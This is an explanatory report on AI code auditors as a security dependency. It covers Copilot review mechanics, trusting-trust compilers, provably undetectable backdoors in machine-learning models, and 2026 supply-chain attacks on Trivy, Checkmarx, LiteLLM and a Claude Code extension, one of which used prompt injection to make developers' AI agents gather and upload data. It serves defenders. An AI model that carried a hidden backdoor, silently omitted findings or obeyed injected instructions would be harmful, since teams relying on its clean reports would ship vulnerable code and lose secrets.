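# AI code auditors as a security dependency: compromise, blind spots and how to check the checker

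## What AI code auditors do and how teams come to depend on them

A code audit is a search through a program's source code for vulnerabilities, mistakes that let an attacker read data, run commands or do other things the owner never meant to allow. People have long done this work by hand, with help from programs that look for known kinds of error. Software teams now also use machine-learning models, and some ship code based on the results. The model then becomes what programmers call a dependency, a part that someone else builds and that the product's safety relies on. If the model misses a vulnerability, the team ships it, and the cause may be something the team can't see, such as the supplier's training data.

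An audit model is the machine-learning model that judges whether code contains vulnerabilities. An audit tool is the product built around that model, including its prompts, software, permissions, hosting and updates. Teams buy the tool, and the supplier can replace the model inside it.

### Kinds of auditor

The oldest automated method is rule-based static analysis, which examines code without running it. Anthropic describes it as matching code against known vulnerability patterns, which catches exposed passwords and outdated encryption but often misses flaws in business logic or broken access control. Anthropic sells a rival product, but the description is fair, since rules catch only the flaws their writers thought of. CodeQL, the rule-based analyser of the code-hosting company GitHub, builds a model of the code and queries it for such patterns, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub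 scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). One advantage of the method is that anyone who can read the rules can work out what they don't cover.

A trained classifier learns from a large set of code samples labeled "vulnerable" or "safe", then scores each new sample. Its criteria are encoded in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, so there are no written rules for a reviewer to read.

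Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, take in code as text and write an assessment of it. They can use the surrounding files and the stated purpose of a change, so they have some chance of detecting a page that checks whether a visitor has logged in but not whether the account shown belongs to that visitor. But the same model with the same prompt may flag a bug on one pass and miss it on the next.

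An agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model issues a command, the software runs it, and the output goes back to the model. GitHub's Copilot code review works this way, and GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced a broader set of shell tools (operating-system commands) for validating the code under review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex Security*, OpenAI's agent first builds a threat model of the project, an account of what an attacker might want and where the attacker could get in, and then tests suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment. A successful test is far better evidence than a model's opinion, but testing can only confirm or dismiss vulnerabilities that the model already suspects.

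### One pull request, from opening to merge

A pull request is a proposed code change that a developer, or increasingly a coding agent, submits for review before it is merged, or added to the main code. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a GitHub post of 30 November 2026 that follows a small example, a change to the code that looks up products in a catalogue and keeps recent results in a cache.

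Three AI reviewers examine the change independently. All three flag that the code passes the cache a time in seconds instead of milliseconds. Two flag that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One incorrectly warns that a missing product will crash the page. A file outside the pull request already handles that case.

The tool then has to merge the three lists, which it can do by counting votes. If one vote is enough, the developer sees both real bugs and the mistaken warning. If the tool requires two votes, only the real bugs remain. If it requires all three, the renaming bug is dropped too. Alternatively, another model can act as an aggregator, open the file outside the pull request, drop the mistaken warning and keep both bugs, but this takes longer and costs more.

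The remaining findings appear as comments on the pull request. Since 1 September 2026 the overview has also included an approval assessment, which shows whether Copilot rates the change as ready. The assessment alone does not affect merging. But many repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) require a set number of approvals before a merge, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that administrators can turn on to make Copilot's approval count towards that number. If the developer pushes new commits afterwards, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. Otherwise, the change can merge once the other required checks pass.

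None of the bugs in GitHub's example is a vulnerability. A vulnerability would take the same route.

### Misses, false alarms and clean reports

A miss is a real vulnerability that the auditor does not report (a false negative). A false alarm is a report of a vulnerability that is not there (a false positive). Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the auditor reports:

recall = real vulnerabilities reported ÷ (real vulnerabilities reported + misses)

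Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and it can differ widely from recall. In GitHub's example, requiring three votes gives 100% precision and 50% recall, so every comment is correct but half the bugs go unreported. A developer who judges the tool by its comments will think well of it, because the comments don't show what it missed.

Recall is also much harder to measure, because it requires knowing how many real flaws the code contains. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes a fixed test GitHub built for this, with 219 pull requests and a reference collection of validated findings. Live code has no such list, so GitHub estimates recall there by comparing Copilot's findings with those of other agents or humans. By that method, Copilot's most thorough setting finds 67% of real issues of all kinds. The estimate leaves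 out bugs that nobody noticed, so the true figure is probably lower.

A clean report is an audit result that lists no vulnerability. It is tempting to read it as a statement that the code has none, but a tool can produce one in several other ways:

- The audit model examined the flawed code and missed the flaw.
- A reviewer inside the tool found the flaw and a filter removed it. In Copilot's cheapest setting four reviewers vote, and a bug that only one of them spots can fall below the threshold, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) points out.
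- The tool never examined the code in question. GitHub's standard AI scan selects files and functions within a time limit. Copilot's reviews list skipped and excluded files under a heading of their own, which is to GitHub's credit, though somebody has to read it.
- The tool looked only briefly. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of 17 November, introduced an adaptive setting that matches the depth of review to each pull request and gives routine changes a quick pass. Whether a change is routine is then one more thing for the software to get wrong.

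### What the verdict depends on

For a hosted service such as Copilot code review, the verdict rests on at least seven parts.

| Part | What it contributes | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the audit model learned | The model's supplier, and indirectly whoever wrote the material | Very little, for commercial models |
| Weights | Everything the model retained from training | The model's supplier | A model name; for open-weight models the file, though not its meaning |
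| Prompt and chat template | The instructions, and the fixed layout that separates them from the code | The tool's supplier, with additions from the team | The team's additions, seldom the rest |
| Connected tools | Commands the model can run and outside sources it can consult | The supplier, and the repository's administrators | The sources that Copilot reports for a comment |
| Software wrapper | Selection of files, number of reviewers, filtering of findings | The tool's supplier | Some settings and the list of unreviewed files |
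| Host | The machines on which the tool and the model run | The suppliers, or partly the team | The team's own machines only |
| Update channel | The route by which any other part changes | The suppliers | Release notes |

Teams have the most control over the auditor's instructions and connected tools. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of 29 July, announced the general availability of "skills", which are instruction files in a repository folder, and of connections to MCP servers, programs that supply material from issue trackers, documentation and other outside platforms. Anyone who can edit the skills folder can change what the auditor looks for. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of 6 November, describes a list that shows users which skills, servers and instructions contributed to a comment, but the list contains what Copilot reported as its sources. If an instruction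 leads the tool to skip a flaw, no comment appears, so there is no list to check.

Hosting an AI code auditor gives a team less control than it seems to. GitHub's Copilot code review agent runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and teams can use their own machines for it (*Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026). They then host the software around the model, but the weights of commercial models stay on servers the team does not run.

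An AI auditor can also change after a team starts relying on it. The notice of 6 November mentions, among its bug fixes, that Copilot can switch to another eligible model when the preferred one is unavailable. On 30 November GitHub withdrew one version of Anthropic's Claude from all Copilot products because Anthropic had ended access to it. For business customers, GitHub turned on the suggested replacement automatically unless an administrator had opted out. Decisions by GitHub's own suppliers can therefore affect how a team's code is reviewed before it is merged. Changes to parts of the tool other than the model can matter too. GitHub has described how Copilot's reviews got worse when engineers replaced the reviewer's own tools for exploring code with supposedly better ones from another product.

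### Damage and silence

An audit tool can do harm by misusing its permissions or by failing to report a flaw. An agent that runs commands and holds credentials can leak secrets or alter code, and the attackers who compromised releases of security scanners in 2026 exploited this kind of access. This misuse tends to leave traces, such as an odd network connection or an unexplained commit. When the tool fails to report a flaw, the only result is a clean report that looks exactly like one for sound code.

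Aviation has a precise vocabulary for a closely related distinction. RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), usually cited by its number, DO-330, is the aviation standard for qualifying a software tool, that is, for showing that engineers can rely on it. The criteria that sort tools come from its companion for airborne software, DO-178C, because DO-330 leaves each industry to define its own, as the toolmaker AdaCore explains. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* lists three:

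- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could therefore insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a verification step and could fail to detect an error, and whose output also justifies dropping or reducing other steps.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error but does not serve to justify cutting anything else.

A single AI product can fall under all three. When a developer accepts a fix that Copilot proposes, the output enters the program and could insert an error. When Copilot only comments and people go on doing every other check, the worst outcome is a failure to detect. When a team takes a clean security report as grounds to skip the human approval, which used to cover design and correctness as well, the tool has moved to Criterion 2 without any change to its code. What changed was the team's use of it.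 (Theft of credentials falls outside the scheme altogether, since the criteria concern only errors in the finished software.)

For the most safety-critical aircraft software, a tool that could insert an error needs qualification at level 1, the strictest of five, while a tool under Criterion 2 needs only level 4, according to a table from Rapita Systems. The aviation rules are thus much stricter about tools that could insert errors than about tools that could miss them. This ranking probably doesn't carry over to security, because an attacker may be actively looking for an undetected vulnerability, while an undetected error in flight software causes harm when circumstances happen to trigger it.

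A tool doesn't need qualification if somebody independently verifies its output. According to discussion papers from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), if the tool could fail to detect an error, that check has to include the activity the tool was supposed to replace. A reported vulnerability is fairly easy to verify, because one can try it, but verifying a clean report means doing the audit again. FAS also reads DO-330 as requiring, at the four stricter levels, that the tools used to build or check a tool be qualified too if nobody verifies their output. For an audit model, the nearest equivalent would be the software that gathers its training data and adjusts its weights.

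None of this binds the makers of web software, who face no such rule.

### How far reliance has gone

The volume of code awaiting review pushes teams toward AI reviewers. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the security company ArmorCode, which Help Net Security reported in December 2026, 40% named the amount of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from about March 2026, reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, after a tenfold rise in use since its launch the previous April. GitHub also claims to have detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, but this is an internal count and doesn't show how many were missed.

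Some of this reliance began without teams choosing it. GitHub released a separate product, Code Quality, on 20 July 2026, and switching it on also set up automatic Copilot reviews of pull requests. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed this in August. Later that month, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

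Dedicated security scanners have mostly left the final decision to a person. OpenAI's product began as Aardvark and became Codex Security, a research preview, on 6 March 2026, according to a note on OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. OpenAI said then that the product had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Security, entered public beta on 30 April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic said hundreds of organisations had already used it. The tool proposes patches, and Anthropic promises in *Claude Security* that none ships without the user's approval. Even so, one customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* was connecting the tool directly to the company's vulnerability management programme, partly to reduce the sorting of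 findings in between. Anthropic chose the quotation, but it clearly shows what customers want.

AI tools are starting to replace humans in approving code changes. GitHub's version of September 2026 is a public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. Anthropic followed on 23 November with the beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, repair them and, where a team's policy permits, approve them. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* reports that the policy is a file in ordinary language and that merging can then happen automatically. Anthropic warns that the tool may miss security vulnerabilities and recommends that most customers start in observation-only mode, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

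The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the fullest account of where this leads. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) says the team aims for the least human review time that does not raise reverts (withdrawals of merged changes) or incidents. A Japanese summary, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, describes each layer of the process. Claude writes about 90% of the code. Daily changes across Anthropic's shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Several agents look for bugs in each pull request, others vote on the findings, and a separate automated review covers security. A classifier then assigns a risk tier. High-risk changes need two human approvals and medium-risk changes need one. Low-risk changes, such as documentation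 or internal features, need none once the automated checks pass. An open finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes it with a reason.

As a result, people know less about the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. As evidence that the arrangement works, Anthropic says that between June and September the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by over 40%, figures that ITPro repeats. These figures are decent evidence about ordinary bugs, which users run into and complain about, but weak evidence about vulnerabilities, because a missed one causes no revert or incident until somebody finds it.

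## Why inspecting a tool cannot establish that it is trustworthy

A team that wants better evidence about an audit tool than the supplier's own figures will probably start by inspecting it. The team can read the prompts and the software, if the supplier publishes them, and test the model on some code. Compilers have given programmers a reason to doubt this kind of check since the 1970s. A compiler translates source code (the text people write and read) into an executable (the instructions a machine runs).

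### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984) presented the argument in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He had come across the idea in an Air Force review of the Multics operating system. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) identifies the review as Karger and Schell's from 1974.

The lecture starts with a harmless change to the C compiler, the addition of a symbol for the vertical tab character. The compiler was itself written in C, so each version translated the source code of the next. To add the symbol, programmers write the character's number, 11, into the source code, compile it once and install the result. They can then define the symbol in terms of itself and remove the number from the source code, because the installed executable supplies it to every later version. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning'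 program as I have seen".

He then used the same trick for an attack. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that put both alterations back in whenever the compiler translated its own source code. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the alterations from the source. The source code of both programs was now clean, but the installed compiler still added the attack to every new compiler built with it.

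As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People inspect source code, but the machine runs an executable.
2. The compiler that makes the executable can add behaviour that the source code does not contain.
3. The compiler is an executable too, and an earlier compiler made it, so reading its source code settles no more than reading the program's did.
4. An altered compiler can recognise its own source code and copy the alteration into its successor.

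Clean source code for a program and its compiler does not show that the running program is clean, because the compiler binary may have been altered. An altered compiler can copy the alteration into new versions of itself. Without that copying, a team could remove the alteration by recompiling the compiler from clean source.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the victims noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which was caused by a bug. They tinkered with it until the attack stopped copying itself, though Thompson isn't sure they understood what they had broken. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* gives the more common version of the story, in which the victims never noticed. Criminals have since carried out the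 simpler half of the attack, without the self-copying. In 2015 a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps, by one security company's estimate.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. His premises don't support a claim that strong, and nobody could follow it in practice. Wheeler replies that everyone has to trust other people's work, and that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check it independently.

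### Checking one compiler with another

Switching to a different compiler doesn't remove the risk of a compromised compiler, because the team then depends on the new one. Compiling the same source code with two compilers and comparing the results doesn't work either, because even uncompromised compilers produce different instructions from the same source, and no general method can decide whether two executables behave alike.

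Wheeler avoids this problem with an extra round of compiling, a method he calls diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer came up with the original idea, which he described in a few sentences. To check a compiler A that it doubts, a team needs A's source code, the source code of A's parent (the compiler that built A) and another compiler, T.

1. The team compiles the parent's source code with T. The new parent contains different instructions from the old one, because T translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
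2. The team compiles A's source code with this new parent.
3. The team compares the result with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, b) stands for the result of compiling source code s with executable b, the team is testing whether

c(source of A, c(source of parent, T)) = A

The old parent and the new one are two compiled versions of the same source code. If both are faithful to it, they follow the same rules when they compile A's source code, so their output must be identical even though their own binaries differ. If the old parent had added extra code to A, the new parent would normally not add it, and the two files would differ. A match therefore means that A corresponds to its source code, unless T contains an alteration that leads to exactly the same extra bits. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since an embedded timestamp can also cause one.

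The method assumes that the parent is deterministic, meaning it produces the same output every time from the same input. The other compiler, T, must be able to compile the parent's source code, but it can be slow and can even produce code for a different kind of processor. Wheeler points out that T could also be malicious, provided that nothing malicious in it affects this compilation. The defender chooses T after the attacker has finished, and can write one from scratch.

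However, T must be different enough. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can rebuild a whole operating system, ran the check on three Linux distributions with three major versions of the compiler GCC and got identical files every time. Wheeler welcomes the result but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because versions of the same compiler have so much in common.

Passing Wheeler's test gives a team good reason to believe that the source code it reads describes the program it runs, but the team still has to read that code. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls that report usage data into the programs it compiled. Wheeler's method would not normally catch that sort of thing.

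### From compilers to audit models

Thompson thought his attack would have worked as well in any program that handles other programs as it did in a compiler. An audit model handles programs, so his premises are worth re-examining with the model in the compiler's place.

What people inspect differs from what the machine runs, and the gap is wider for an audit model because its weights are not translated from readable text that someone wrote. The nearest things to source code are the training program and the training data. Suppliers of commercial models rarely hand over either, and even a person who had both couldn't work out by reading them how the model will assess a particular function. The number 11 in the C compiler was unusual because it was recorded only in the executable, whereas nearly everything a trained model has learned is recorded only in its weights.

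A tool's maker can add behaviour that does not appear in the inspected text. This is true of models too, and researchers have deliberately trained such behaviour into them in the experiments described in "Poisoned and backdoored audit models". Thompson's compiler inserted the flaw itself, whereas an audit model that only comments can do harm only by leaving somebody else's flaw out of its report. This limits attackers less than it may seem to, because ordinary programmers introduce flaws by accident. If the tool also writes fixes that developers accept, the model can add a flaw much as the compiler did.

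The premise that carries over best to AI code auditors is that the tool doing the checking is itself a product nobody has fully checked. A team can cite the supplier's evaluation of the tool as a reason to believe a clean report. But that evaluation also ran on software, and its answer key may have come partly from other models, as in GitHub's estimate of Copilot's recall. Each of those models has its own maker and history, so the team eventually relies on something it hasn't examined.

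An altered compiler copies the alteration into the next version it compiles. An audit model does not normally do this, because the supplier trains the next model on data without using the old one. The exception is when the supplier uses the old model's output as training data. If flawed code that the old model passed enters the training set labelled "safe", the new model may learn to miss the same flaws, even without an attacker. A backdoor is less likely to carry over this way, because the output would have to include cases in which the backdoor was active.

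The software around the model comes closer to Thompson's loop. Claude writes most of Claude Code and agents review it, so each version of the tool helps produce the next. A person can still read that code, unlike the model's weights.

Wheeler's remedy does not work for models. The rules of a programming language determine what a compiled program must do, but many different sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well, so there is no single correct set to compare against. Training is also not normally reproducible bit for bit. It starts from random numbers, and a large run splits its sums across many processors, so the order of addition can vary, and so can the rounding. Two runs will normally produce different files even if nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. A supplier could make training reproducible with enough effort, but anyone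 checking the result would need the data and the money for a second training run.

Another supplier's model can't serve as T either, because two sound auditors will still disagree about a lot of code. The section "When a second auditor or a human reviewer helps" covers other reasons to use several auditors.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

If reading can't establish whether a model is trustworthy, a team can test the model on code for which the team already knows the right answer. Testing works well against honest mistakes. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether it also works against a dishonest supplier.

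"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that buys a model to decide on loans. The model is accurate when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the supplier has built in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue. The supplier can now charge applicants for advice on which insignificant digits to change so that the bank approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no algorithm that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

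For a tester who can only send inputs and read answers, the proof covers any model whatsoever. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The supplier adds a signature check to the model, which then works like this:

- If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the supplier wants.
- Otherwise, it gives the answer the original model would have given.

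A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, so every input they try gets the original model's answer. Measured accuracy is therefore unchanged, as recall would be for an audit model. Trying huge numbers of inputs doesn't help either. In a simpler version that Goldwasser and colleagues present first, any given input triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the secret in bits. With n = 128, someone who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of triggering it.

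The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, so a team that rejects this assumption would also have reason to distrust encrypted connections.

A tester who can see the weights may well spot the signature check, because this construction does not disguise it. The tester still could not find an input that triggers it.

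The same paper has a stronger result for testers who can see the weights, but it covers far fewer models, only two kinds of small network. Each has one hidden layer that the training program fills with random numbers. The supplier runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. For one kind of network, a tester with the weights and all the training data would have to solve lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, to detect the tampering. For the other, the tester would have to solve a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis in a form that researchers believe to be infeasible. So proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data isn't enough unless it also covers where the random numbers came from.

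The query-only result makes no assumptions about the model, so in principle it applies to a language model that answers whether some code is safe. A dishonest supplier of a hosted tool has an even easier option, which is to put the signature check in ordinary software next to the model, where no customer can look. The result about visible weights does not apply to today's language models, because the proof requires the tampered numbers to stay fixed, and ordinary training keeps adjusting all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their theorems therefore do not rule out a good detector for an audit model with published weights.

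The theorems also don't show that any audit model has a backdoor, or that a real attacker would build one this carefully. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has much cruder methods than a supplier who controls the whole process, and the same researchers expect backdoors planted through bad examples to leave statistical traces. Their summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, is right about the worst case, but it isn't a reason to stop looking for carelessly made backdoors.

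### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Training a model a little further may not disable a backdoor that a team can't find. The 2022 paper shows that any network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same answers as before but isn't changed by further training of the usual kind. Adding random noise to the inputs works better, but only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and the supplier may know how much noise to expect.

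Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to remove backdoors from a model without first detecting them, under strict conditions. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. Their example is close to a code audit. A tax authority screens returns with a model it bought, and officials examine only the returns the model flags and accept the rest.

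The method goes back to a 1980s trick for getting right answers from a faulty program. For example, a program might add and subtract whole numbers, keep only the last two digits, and be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 85, the user picks a random number, say 46, and has the program compute 37 + 46 = 83 and 85 − 46 = 39. The program then adds 83 and 39 to get 122, which it shortens to 22. This is the right answer, even though the program was never asked to add 37 and 85. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the round fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong result very unlikely.

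The equivalent for a model is to query it on random inputs instead of the one an attacker may have prepared. Suppose the correct answers are a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with the original, queries the model on both and extends the line through their answers to estimate the answer for the original. Repeating this and taking the median keeps occasional bad answers from distorting the result. The estimate is less precise than a direct answer because errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

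Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods work when several conditions hold:

- The right answers are close to a simple mathematical rule. It can be linear or polynomial, or a yes-or-no rule with a few dominant components, such as a shallow decision tree.
- The inputs are spread evenly over their whole range.
- The model is accurate on average. The defender can check this with random samples, but the bar can be very high. In one of their cases the permitted error rate shrinks with the square of the number of inputs.
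- The attacker controls the model but not the facts it is supposed to predict.

The proof then guarantees that the answers are essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, but not that each answer is correct.

Finding vulnerabilities does not meet most of these conditions. Changing one character can make a safe program unsafe, so a simple rule is unlikely to describe the task, and real programs are a tiny and very uneven sample of all possible text. Audit models also make too many mistakes. Determining whether a page checks who owns an account has no obvious counterpart to adding and subtracting 46.

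A team can still defend against a backdoor in its audit tool without detecting it. If people keep reviewing every change to login and payment code, whatever the tool reports, the backdoor is much less useful to an attacker. This uses up some of the review time that the team bought the tool to save.

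## Compromised releases and changed services

An attacker can abuse an audit tool without touching the model by altering the ordinary software that delivers it to users, such as a package, a code editor extension or a step in an automated build. If the altered software ships under its usual name, the release is compromised. Attackers did this to several security and AI tools in 2026, and most of the victims published incident reports detailed enough to check which precautions would have worked.

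### Trivy, February and March 2026

Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, is a conventional program that compares software components with lists of known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically on every change, usually through an "action", a ready-made step for GitHub's automated jobs.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced credentials but missed some, and the intruders kept their access.

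In *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, Robert describes an early attack aimed at AI tools. A tampered Trivy extension for code editors, available for about 34 hours, used prompt injection (text that a model treats as an instruction) to make AI agents on developers' own machines collect information and upload it. Robert found no public repository of the kind the extension was supposed to create, so the attack may have had no victims.

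The main attack began on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC, when the intruders moved 76 of the Trivy action's 77 version tags (75 by another count in the same post). A tag is a label that points to one state of the code, and whoever controls the repository can point it somewhere else. Pipelines that fetched a version by its tag received malicious code, although nobody had edited their settings. The forged versions kept the original authors' names, dates and messages. The intruders also used one of the project's service accounts to start its release automation, which published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4.

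The code added to the action collected passwords and keys, sent them away and then ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but it also lists the tampered action as available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the intruders returned, published two more malicious versions and made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua hired the incident-response company Sygnia, removed the malicious releases, restored the tags and locked down its automated accounts.

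Aqua reports no sign that the attack reached its commercial product. Aqua builds that product on separate systems and deliberately keeps the product's copy of Trivy behind the free version. That copy also goes through a security review before it is used.

### Checkmarx, March to May 2026

Trivy's users included Checkmarx, another security company, which publishes KICS, a conventional scanner for the files that describe servers and networks. Checkmarx (2026) believes the Trivy attack gave intruders access to its GitHub repositories on 19 March. On 23 March the intruders published malicious versions of two editor extensions and two GitHub actions.

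Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* counts 35 hijacked tags on the KICS action, which went offline shortly after a user reported the problem. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that all 91 tags on the other action were compromised, which was more damage than Checkmarx had first made clear.

Checkmarx removed the malicious code and replaced the credentials it thought the intruders had seen, but the attack continued. On 30 March somebody copied data out of the company's repositories, and the criminal group LAPSUS$ published it on 25 April. On 22 April a second wave brought a malicious KICS image (a packaged copy ready to run), a malicious action and more malicious extensions. On 9 May a tampered Checkmarx plugin appeared for Jenkins, another build system. Checkmarx thinks the attackers used access they had gained in March, although its investigators found no activity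 inside its environment after 22 April.

The April wave also reached the password manager Bitwarden. Robert reports in *Checkmarx KICS compromised* that a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line program was available for about an hour and a half on 22 April, because Bitwarden's repository used the Checkmarx action. Bitwarden says the attackers did not access any users' stored passwords.

Checkmarx warns customers that running its scanner on their code won't reveal whether the attack affected them. The malicious code ran in the build environment and left no vulnerability in the code under review. Customers had to search their own logs, which Checkmarx can't see.

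### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many suppliers in the same way, so it could easily be part of an AI audit tool. The company behind it ran Trivy as a security check in its own build pipeline. Its chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three causes of what followed:

- The pipeline did not fix the version of Trivy it used.
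- Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment.
- The credentials for publishing new releases were stored permanently in that environment.

A scanner that only needed to read code could therefore also read the credentials used to publish releases. On 24 March, attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install packages from. These versions also stole credentials.

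LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down into stages. The first report alone took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive, which is longer than LiteLLM's figure for the whole exposure.

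The malware was discovered partly by luck. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug made it start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and compared earlier packages with their source code. It published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign had already hit another legitimate package, the telephony software telnyx, on 27 March.

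### The Claude Code extension, October 2026

In the October case the tampered product was itself an AI tool, the extension that puts Claude Code inside a code editor. On 29 October somebody published an altered version in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor owned by SpaceX. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the altered version was live from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

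The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the code sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names of settings likely to hold keys or passwords, but not their values. It also tried to give the attacker lasting remote access, which Cursor says failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) notes that the code still sent the data and installed the parts meant to survive a restart. Uninstalling the extension could leave those parts behind, so Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines and replace every credential on them.

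How the attacker got in is unclear. Cursor says Anthropic did not develop the malicious version of the Claude Code extension, but *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that it appeared under Anthropic's verified publisher account. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports that Cursor hasn't explained the intrusion and that Anthropic found no compromise of its own systems or staff laptops. Cursor removed the extension, shut down the whole marketplace, checked the other extensions, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the service.

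### From scanners to AI audit tools

The attacks on Trivy and KICS show how exposed any automated auditor is. Neither tool is a machine-learning model, so the attacks are not evidence about whether audit models can be trusted. An automated auditor runs on every change, often with access to secrets, and teams update it readily because a newer security tool seems safer. An AI audit tool is exposed in the same way and often needs more access, since an agent has to run commands and contact a model service. Its settings are also worth stealing. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* advises anyone hit in April to assume that the attackers also took the configuration files of AI assistants.

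The attackers wanted credentials and access, and none of these reports describes an altered audit result. In the Trivy case, the attackers left the results alone, which helped to hide the theft. But code that runs before a scanner, with the same permissions, could presumably change which files the scanner reads or delete findings from its output. The team would then get a clean report even though the model itself was sound. This hasn't been shown for an AI audit tool, but it would need no more access than the Trivy attackers had.

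### Model files, copies and look-alikes

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to download the model as a file, and some file formats can run hidden code when loaded. Much machine-learning software has used Python's pickle format, which stores both data and instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include system commands, so a malicious file can do damage before the model audits any code. The newer safetensors format prevents this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, but the numbers can still encode hidden behaviour, as "Poisoned and backdoored audit models" explains.

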